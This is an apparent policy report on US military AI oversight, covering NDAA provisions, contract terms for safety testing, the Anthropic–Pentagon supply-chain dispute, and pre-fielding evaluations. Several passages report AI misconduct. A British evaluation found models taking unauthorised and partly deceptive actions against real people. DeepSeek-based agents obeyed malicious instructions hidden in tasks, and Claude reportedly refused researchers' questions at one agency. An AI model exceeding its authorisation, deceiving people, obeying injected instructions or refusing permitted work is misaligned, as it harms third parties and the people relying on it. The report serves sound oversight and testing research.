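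In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the department had created the committee on time or held a meeting, and no later announcement seems to have settled either question. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may have met privately. In March Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans. Basumallik and colleagues point out that even a committee that began on time might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

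The report is the first thing outsiders can check. The committee then has 11 months to act on its findings, and nothing further is due in that time. Researchers could use those months to ask members such as Banks to request specific answers, for example how the department tested human override and under what conditions.

### Who can claim credit?

Advocacy groups often publish lists of successes after an NDAA passes. For example, *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes section 1535. "Win" can mean that a group caused a result or only that it liked the result.

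The group itself traces the final wording to section 1626 of the Senate's version and section 235 of the House's, which shows that much of the content was in the two bills before negotiators merged them. Anyone who lobbied only at the end could have protected the provision or changed some of its wording, but could not have originated it. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims to have helped one provision survive the negotiations, but the claim seems to refer to the item listed before section 1535.

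A claim to have saved a provision needs evidence that someone was trying to remove it. There is better evidence of opposition to the Gain AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers first access to AI chips. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a campaign against the measure in 2025 with White House support, and it disappeared from the bill. Banks, its sponsor, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. He is not neutral, but Nvidia was a known opponent and the result matched what it wanted.

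A group's claim to have written part of a law is easier to test if the group published its request before Congress published a draft. Readers can then check whether distinctive wording from the request appears later in the law. The Project On Government Oversight came close to this practice when it sent Congress its recommendations and later reported where they stood in *POGO’s FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* (2026). Matching words still don't prove influence, because a member may have had the same idea or copied it from someone else. The staff member who drafted the section would know where the wording came from, but staff have good reasons not to say.

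In its summary of the law, Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the steering committee as led by the Secretary of Defense. Under the law, the Secretary only creates the committee, and two other officials lead it. The error is small, but it matters to anyone deciding whom to brief.

### Section 1533 and the assessment of AI models

Section 1533 is less ambitious than the steering committee but may affect more systems. It requires the Secretary to form a team, headed by the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles, but Congress left the department to set the standards a model must meet.

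The timetable in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) runs as follows:

- 1 June 2026: the team exists.
- 1 January 2027: the Secretary has chosen organisations to lead on particular uses of AI.
- 1 June 2027: the framework is complete.
- 1 January 2028: the department has assessed all its major AI systems.
- 31 December 2030: the team ends, after the Secretary has named a successor.

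Researchers who want to influence the framework therefore have until about the spring of 2027. They may not have to persuade the department to repeat their tests, because the framework must include a way to use assessments by other government agencies. A result from the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, could count towards the department's own requirements.

The definition of a "major" system is the weak point. Among other conditions, a system qualifies only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and a security failure could do serious damage. A vehicle detector used by 40 drone crews wouldn't qualify, however many targets it identified. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same objection and add that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. Congress could fix this by extending the definition to any system that helps select targets.

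The other difficulty is that the department may decide how to buy models before it decides how to assess them, unless the officials responsible for each coordinate. In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update its purchasing procedures within 120 days so that it could bring in new models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, about eight months before the framework is due.

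### How a mandate fails

A missed deadline usually brings no penalty. Under section 1533, for example, each briefing is due within 30 days after the department completes a step, so the department owes no briefing if it never completes the step. A better draft would require a briefing on a fixed date, whether or not the work was finished.

Congress sometimes backs its requirements with penalties that affect officials directly. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Such limits can get a report delivered on time, but they can't ensure its quality.

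Waivers let the department legally set a rule aside. The ban on DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI allows the Secretary to make exceptions case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A waiver can be sensible, since researchers may need to study a banned model. Section 1061 of the same Act requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives a review under Directive 3000.09, and to give them an unclassified account of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length. Congress had already required yearly reports on the autonomous weapons approved under the directive. The public may still not see any of this information, but committee members can now use it to ask informed questions.

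The NDAA authorises spending, but a separate appropriations act provides the funds. Section 1535 came with no staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy senior officials may pass the work to subordinates who lack the authority to settle disagreements. A new programme can also be delayed when Congress extends the previous year's funding instead of passing an appropriations act, because such extensions generally forbid new starts. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, fiscal year 2025 was the first that the armed forces spent entirely under such an extension.

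Congress can also lose interest. Field's comparison of the fiscal 2027 bills lists the removal of about 40 reporting requirements and the repeal of dozens of earlier provisions. Much of that is probably overdue, since writing reports nobody reads takes time from people who could be testing. But a researcher who spent years getting a reporting requirement into law should check whether each new bill repeals it.

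### The fiscal 2027 bill in December 2026

Senators proposed more safeguards for military AI in 2026 than in any recent year. In March Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, spy on Americans or kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Kirsten Gillibrand's bill has similar prohibitions. She planned to offer parts of it as an NDAA amendment. Chris Coons and Jack Reed focused on testing and certification. Mark Kelly proposed rules on human judgment and, with the Republican Tom Cotton, a study of how AI affects its users' skills.

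Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put several recommendations from the research literature into law. It would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and bar drones that lose contact with their operators from choosing new targets. It would also require AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, a year before Hegseth redefined Responsible AI. The bill applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it might not cover software that recommends targets without being part of a weapon, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways complained of.

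Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares these bills and finds that most treat human judgment as the main safeguard without stating how much time or information an operator needs. A rule requiring a human to approve each strike might not have prevented the strike on a school in Minab during the war with Iran, because commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) blames an outdated database and a system fast enough to make the mistake lethal. The Pentagon had not published a completed investigation, and officials had not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

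Slotkin's bill has the most measurable provision, which would require evidence that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Maven would have failed this standard in its early tests, when it correctly identified 60% of tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% in snow. Researchers could help write the test, which would have to specify how to weigh a missed tank against a false alarm and whether to test the humans and the machine in the same weather.

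Far less of this has reached the main bills. The House version, which passed in July, would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme was in the committee's draft in May and stayed in the bill through committee and the floor. Safety researchers would benefit if the department shared even summaries of those incidents. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the House had not strengthened human control of autonomous weapons.

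The Senate committee's bill supports wider use of AI agents and a possible new command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The full Senate never debated the bill because Democrats blocked it over the Iran war and the level of spending. Staff still began merging it with the House bill in September. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for safeguards in the final text.

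By 4 December the negotiators had not published that text, so none of these safeguards had yet survived the compromise. The AI measures with the clearest path were three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had approved them for inclusion. The bills would not change how the US department tests or uses its own AI.

In November, the law firm Holland & Knight wrote in The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that the NDAA would probably still pass. Bills for any safeguards it leaves out will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with new committee leaders and priorities, and staff will soon begin collecting proposals for fiscal year 2028. A researcher with a tested definition of operator error could offer it to those staff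 within weeks.

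## Getting a finding into requirements, contracts and purchasing rules

Statutes and directives mostly bind officials, but a supplier owes the Defense Department what its contract requires. A safety finding therefore has to reach the contracting officer written as a contract term that the supplier can meet or fail to meet.

### From stated need to renewal

A finding takes a different form at each stage of a purchase, as the table shows for the vehicle detector.

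| Stage | What the finding becomes | For a vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | A performance threshold | A minimum score on vehicles under netting |
| Comparing offers | A test on data the suppliers haven't seen | A trial of every supplier's detector on the same drone footage |
| Signing the contract | A data-rights clause | The right to keep records of the detector's errors and show them to other services |
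| Using the system | A duty to report incidents and a right to retest | Notice of failures that other customers find; a new trial after each update |
| Renewal | A condition for extending the contract | No extension until the detector passes on recent footage |

Skipping an early stage often causes problems later. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get the software quickly. Officials then couldn't hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries, and they are now adding performance measures before they award the next contracts. Data rights are just as hard to add afterwards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial pictures, but couldn't share the results with its state and federal partners because it hadn't obtained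 the rights at the start.

The type of contract also limits what a buyer can ask for. To meet a deadline, another FEMA team placed an order under an existing contract whose terms didn't let the team require testing after the award. The Defense Department often uses "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from the federal purchasing rules. It signed four with leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements are quicker and more flexible, but they include fewer standard protections, so the buyer has to identify and negotiate each safety term.

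Once the system is in use, the supplier and the department each see only some of its failures. Anthropic can't view the department's prompts to its model Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company would hear about failures from its commercial customers, while the department would know about those on its own networks. Both should therefore have a duty to report incidents.

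According to the same court record, the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, but any fixed model can do worse when an enemy changes its camouflage or a unit moves from forest to desert. A contract that allows retesting only after an update would not let the buyer retest in those cases.

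### One requirement, written twice

A programme office that has read the Dutch study might write:

> The detector shall reliably identify military vehicles in operational conditions, including under camouflage.

Nobody could fail this. The supplier can argue about "reliably", and can choose the conditions in which it demonstrates the product. A testable version, with invented figures, might read:

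> The government shall test the detector on drone images that the supplier has not seen, from at least 20 flights at different sites. The detector shall flag at least 285 of 300 listed vehicles under netting or foliage and name the correct type for at least 270. It shall flag no more than four of 5,000 other objects. The government may repeat the test with new images at any time. If an updated detector fails, the supplier shall, within five working days and at no charge, restore the last version that passed.

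The limit of four false alarms comes from the earlier base-rate calculation, in which about nine in ten flags were correct at a false-positive rate of 0.2%. A detector with exactly that rate would average ten false alarms in 5,000 objects and would raise four or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is below 0.2%. A test on 500 objects would be nearly useless for this purpose, because the same detector would raise no false alarms in more than a third of such tests.

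This arithmetic assumes that the objects are independent of one another. Five thousand objects from one afternoon over one village would share the same light and roofs, which is why the clause requires many flights. The extra flights will add to the cost of the trial.

Programme offices have to write such tests themselves. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI don't exist yet. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to use test data that the supplier can't see and that resembles the data in real use. The memorandum exempts national security systems, which by law include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, so a defence buyer could copy the rule but doesn't have to.

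### The guidelines and the toolkit

The department has two sets of tools that could help an official draft such a clause. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. They are worksheets for planning, development and deployment. During planning, a team has to state the task, the baseline that the AI must beat, who controls the data, who might be harmed and how to go back to the old system if the new one fails. The team's plan for going back could become the clause about restoring an earlier version. The unit tried the guidelines on its own projects, including underwater autonomy and predictive maintenance.

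The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit followed in November 2023 and drew on those guidelines. It takes a project team through an online assessment of risks across a system's life and suggests tools for dealing with them. Both are guidance, so a supplier has to follow them only where a contracting officer puts their content into the contract.

Neither office seems to have published how many programmes have used the tools, or what changed as a result. In GAO's study, officials at every selected agency, including the Defense Department, said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. That suggests the tools didn't reach many buyers or didn't help them with contract terms, although some of the purchases began before either tool existed.

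### What auditors found in 13 purchases

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. The defence cases were Maven, an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for an Army combat vehicle and an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved.

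They grouped the problems that officials raised most often into six areas:

- too few technical experts
- uncertain rights over data and intellectual property
- purchasing procedures too slow for the technology
- poorly defined requirements and contract terms
- difficulty testing systems before and after the award
- unpredictable prices

GAO chose the cases for variety and warns that they don't represent all federal purchases. The list also comes largely from interviews, so it shows which problems officials noticed, and a team without technical experts may not notice that its test was poor.

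The lack of shared lessons is better documented. FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse on images of regions outside its training data. They told the supplier but didn't record these problems for other buyers, and FEMA extended its use of the supplier for another year before retiring the system. Readers of the Dutch study would have recognised the problem. Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting suicide risk in survey responses because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. The department kept no record of the lessons, though it had several similar purchases under way.

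Officials said they didn't document lessons because no policy required them to, and GAO found no such requirement in the four agencies' policies. All four agreed to add one and to send their lessons to a shared repository. This should help, but lessons about a fielded weapon's weaknesses may be secret, and suppliers will treat some test results as their own property. Contract clauses are easier to share because they needn't reveal how any system performed. Officials told GAO that they would welcome vetted wording, so a researcher with a tested clause on hidden test data can offer it to them.

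### From RAND's security levels to section 1513

Some findings concern a model's security, whatever its use. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data centre. They also set out five security levels, ranging from one that can stop amateurs to one that can stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

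Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 NDAA requires the department to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys and put the framework into its contracts. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, corrupted training data and theft, and it covers model weights as well as software.

RAND's report and the Act cover the same subject and several of the same specific threats. This overlap doesn't establish that the report influenced the Act, since insider threats and theft appear in most security guides and the Act doesn't adopt RAND's five levels. RAND staff may well have briefed the people who drafted the section, but no public document seems to show it. RAND's influence on industry is much clearer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, uses RAND's numbered levels to state its security recommendations.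 If the department's framework also uses them, its link to RAND will be easy to see.

### The exclusion of certain Chinese models

Section 1532 of the same Act bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, on the department's systems and in contractors' work for the department. The ban also covers certain other companies from China and a few other countries.

A ban by maker is easy to apply and needs no test, but it is an imprecise way to act on a safety finding. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. An American model with the same weakness would remain eligible under section 1532. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a supplier can also adapt one of its models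 and sell the result under another name. A contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose which model its product is based on.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A supplier can also write safety terms that bind the buyer. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the department gave the company top-secret clearance with those terms in place.

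In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic had a separate reason for each restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

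Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later backed away from that claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to the model once the department deploys it.

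On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "we are very close here".

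### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the exclusion, 8 April |
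| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The exclusion remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The difference in wording explains part of the split. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it, because section 4713 covers risks from people with no hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought section 4713 required malice too.

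The courts also read the same events differently. The California court held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to the California court, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

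The case for calling Claude unreliable would have been stronger if the department had run the military version on a few thousand of its own lawful tasks and counted the refusals. Instead, part of the argument was about how unpredictable such models are in general. Judge Gregory Katsas said in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology is no riskier than that of any other "black box" model.

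For now the department can keep Claude out of its contracts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that it had nearly finished moving its classified networks off Anthropic. Contractors must remove Claude when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

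### Who should set the limits?

One argument for supplier restrictions is that the developer has seen its model fail in ways the buyer may not discover for months. Laws also change slowly, and a ministry can quickly rewrite its internal policy, as the new definition of Responsible AI showed, but a contract term stays in place until both parties agree to change it.

The case for leaving lawful use to elected government is also strong. Voters can remove a president but have no say over a chief executive, and a company's policy may change with its owners or its need for money. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer who has built a plan around a model needs to know beforehand that it will work. If each supplier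 had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for each task.

Supplier restrictions are also weaker in practice than either side implies. Anthropic could not enforce its terms through the software or see whether the department kept to them. It would have learned of a breach only if someone leaked it or the department disclosed it.

Anthropic's two restrictions call for different solutions. A test can show whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon. The contract could have barred that use until Claude met a stated error rate in the department's own trials, which would have given neither party a veto. Congress is better placed to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow, because no test can settle that. Until Congress acts, a company that objects can decline the work. Thayer accepts that, and the California court accepts that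 the department may choose its suppliers. They disagree about whether the government may also penalise a company that declines.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes those penalties a real possibility for other firms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A researcher who wants a limit on military AI to last should probably try to get it into a statute or directive rather than rely on a supplier's terms.

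### OpenAI's contract limits

OpenAI's stated limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's. In July 2026 it said its contracts with the department prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

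It isn't clear how these limits fit with a policy that requires "any lawful use" in every AI contract. The department may have made an exception for OpenAI. Or the full clauses may forbid only what the law and the department's own rules already forbid. If so, they would add little protection, and that protection would weaken if the department loosened its rules. OpenAI's summary doesn't show which is true. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its government business.

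Much also depends on what "direct" means. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes a successful entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to control drone swarms. The entrant plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. OpenAI could say that the commander directs the drones and the model only translates. But a mistranslated order could send the drones to the wrong place, so a safety researcher would want the contract to specify an error rate for translation as well.

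### Few suppliers and the buyer's leverage

A buyer can insist on such terms only if it can do without the supplier. Toh and Ayoub analysed procurement data and found that a growing share of the department's AI spending goes to a handful of technology companies. Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. A 2025 Army contract with Palantir is worth up to $10 billion, and four companies share a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. These figures are ceilings rather than amounts paid, and the public record is incomplete because some spending is secret.

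Supplier concentration weakens the buyer most after it has signed a contract. Once thousands of staff rely on one company's system and the buyer's data is stored in it, the company can refuse to hand over its test results and expect to keep the contract. Toh and Ayoub question whether the department has the data it needs to monitor the systems it already owns.

The buyer has some bargaining power. Under one proposal for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, the licence for its targeting AI would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected it and is looking for a cheaper arrangement, according to GAO. The department could also drop Anthropic because it had signed similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, like Anthropic's. Even so, it gave itself about six months to replace Claude.

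In that dispute the department used its bargaining power to remove a supplier's limits. It could use the same power to demand error counts, hidden tests and a right to retest. Maven's managers now give several AI suppliers small contracts and test their products before making a larger purchase. This also leaves them with other suppliers if one refuses a safety clause.

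## Testing AI systems before they are fielded

A buyer who has the right to test a system still has to design a test that resembles its use in the field. Government AI institutes evaluate general-purpose models before anyone builds them into military products, while armed forces run operational tests, in which typical users work with the complete system in realistic conditions.

Suppose a company builds a targeting aid for a brigade headquarters on a commercial language model. An institute can test whether the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document, but not whether a tired captain would notice if it did. The army's testers can watch the captain use the system, but they may have only a few weeks with it and are unlikely to test for hidden instructions unless somebody has told them about the weakness.

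### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

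Defence officials can learn the results privately. The centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts on AI and national security from across government. Its founding members included the CDAO and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

This private route has mattered more since June 2026, when administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. The centre kept testing models internally. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still wasn't publishing assessments, had no permanent head and had been asked to report informally to a White House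 office. Critics fear officials could soften its findings to suit AI companies, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

A contracting officer with no contact on the taskforce has lost a useful source. For example, any buyer who wanted to add a test for hidden instructions could consult the centre's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek and American models.

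Some results still come out through partners. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the centre, with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models still answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers want to know how much a model helps a novice, but exam scores are only indirect evidence of that, because the test did not involve novices trying to make anything. Scale called the benchmark a new tool for government, but no agency seems to have announced a decision based on it.

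### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks the power to regulate, but it has more staff and money than the American centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, while AP puts it at about eight times the centre's $10 million a year.

The institute also has closer personal ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. It also works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute can therefore tell the intelligence agencies about a weakness it finds without describing it in a public report.

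Developers publish some of the British institute's findings in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately, but a defence buyer without inside access to either government can learn more from the British work.

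### One evaluation and who acted on it

In July 2026 the British institute evaluated the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off important safety filters. The models took 19 unauthorised actions, some of them deceptive, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

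The institute said the 19 actions stemmed from a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 separate incidents. Without the number of runs, readers can't calculate failure rates from the counts of 17 and two, or conclude that one model is eight times worse than the other. Because the filters were missing, the result is also a poor guide to how often the commercial products would act this way.

The institute was the first to respond to the result, and began building new network controls and real-time monitoring for its own tests. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, confirmed that the activity had broken its terms of service. No defence ministry has publicly said that it changed a contract or test plan in response, although the finding is relevant to any military system that gives a model access to a network.

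An evaluation can also have little effect on a decision that seems to need it. In June the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took them offline. The American centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on a decision shaped by people close to the president.

US intelligence agencies ran their own exercise with Anthropic's Mythos on highly secure government systems. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, which didn't mean that it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into" almost all the classified systems. An official deciding how urgently to act would need to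 know which account is right, but no public test report settles it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

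The NSA has a key role in the scheme and wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but Nolan reports that officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews.

The administration discussed the framework with AI companies on 4 August but has not published it. Nolan's sources say it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Neither condition has a clear definition. Companies are supposed to submit versions nearly ready for release, which the government would hold in secure environments with detailed logs of who used them. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

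Publishing the threshold for a cyber test would show hostile states what the NSA can measure, and a developer could tune a model to stay just below it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

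The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme also misses any developer that declines to take part, and that the review may be too short to find every risk.

For a military buyer, a bigger limitation is that the benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model could complete the review without anyone checking whether it ranks targets sensibly, and a detector for military vehicles would never be reviewed at all. An officer who hears that the NSA has reviewed a model therefore needs to know what the review tested.

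### Passing results between the two kinds of test

A military tester can use an institute's finding only if it comes with enough detail to repeat the test. The tester needs to know which version of the model the institute tested, whether the model's safeguards were on, which tools and networks it could use, how many runs there were, and how many failed. For example, a finding that the model "sometimes exceeds its instructions" is too vague to plan a trial around. If the report added that this happened when the model had internet access and a task it couldn't finish, the tester could recreate that situation on a closed network.

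The military tester then finds out whether the weakness matters in the complete system. An alarming model result could matter much less if the product gives the model no network connection or requires a person to approve each message before it is sent. But a model that did well alone could do badly in a headquarters where officers give it contradictory reports and copy its answers without its warnings.

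Results from operational tests should also go back to the institutes. If a test exposes a failure that seems to start in the model, an institute could check whether other models share it. Secrecy is the usual obstacle, because the test may use classified images. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the American centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

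### From a hazard to a condition on fielding

In an operational test, a hazard is a way that using the system could cause harm. Testers turn each hazard into a test case by setting up a situation where the harm could occur, and they agree on a pass mark before seeing any results. A condition on fielding then states what users may do with the system, given how it performed.

The table shows this for a fictional system with a vehicle detector and an AI agent that requests more drone pictures. The pass marks are illustrative.

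| Hazard | Test case | Pass mark | Condition if the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector calls a friendly vehicle under netting an enemy one | 299 drone passes over friendly vehicles under netting at many sites | No friendly vehicle named as an enemy | Crews may use it to find vehicles under netting but not to identify them |
| Crews accept a wrong identification | Typical crews work normal shifts while testers plant 59 wrong answers | Crews catch all 59 | Another person identifies each vehicle without seeing the machine's answer |
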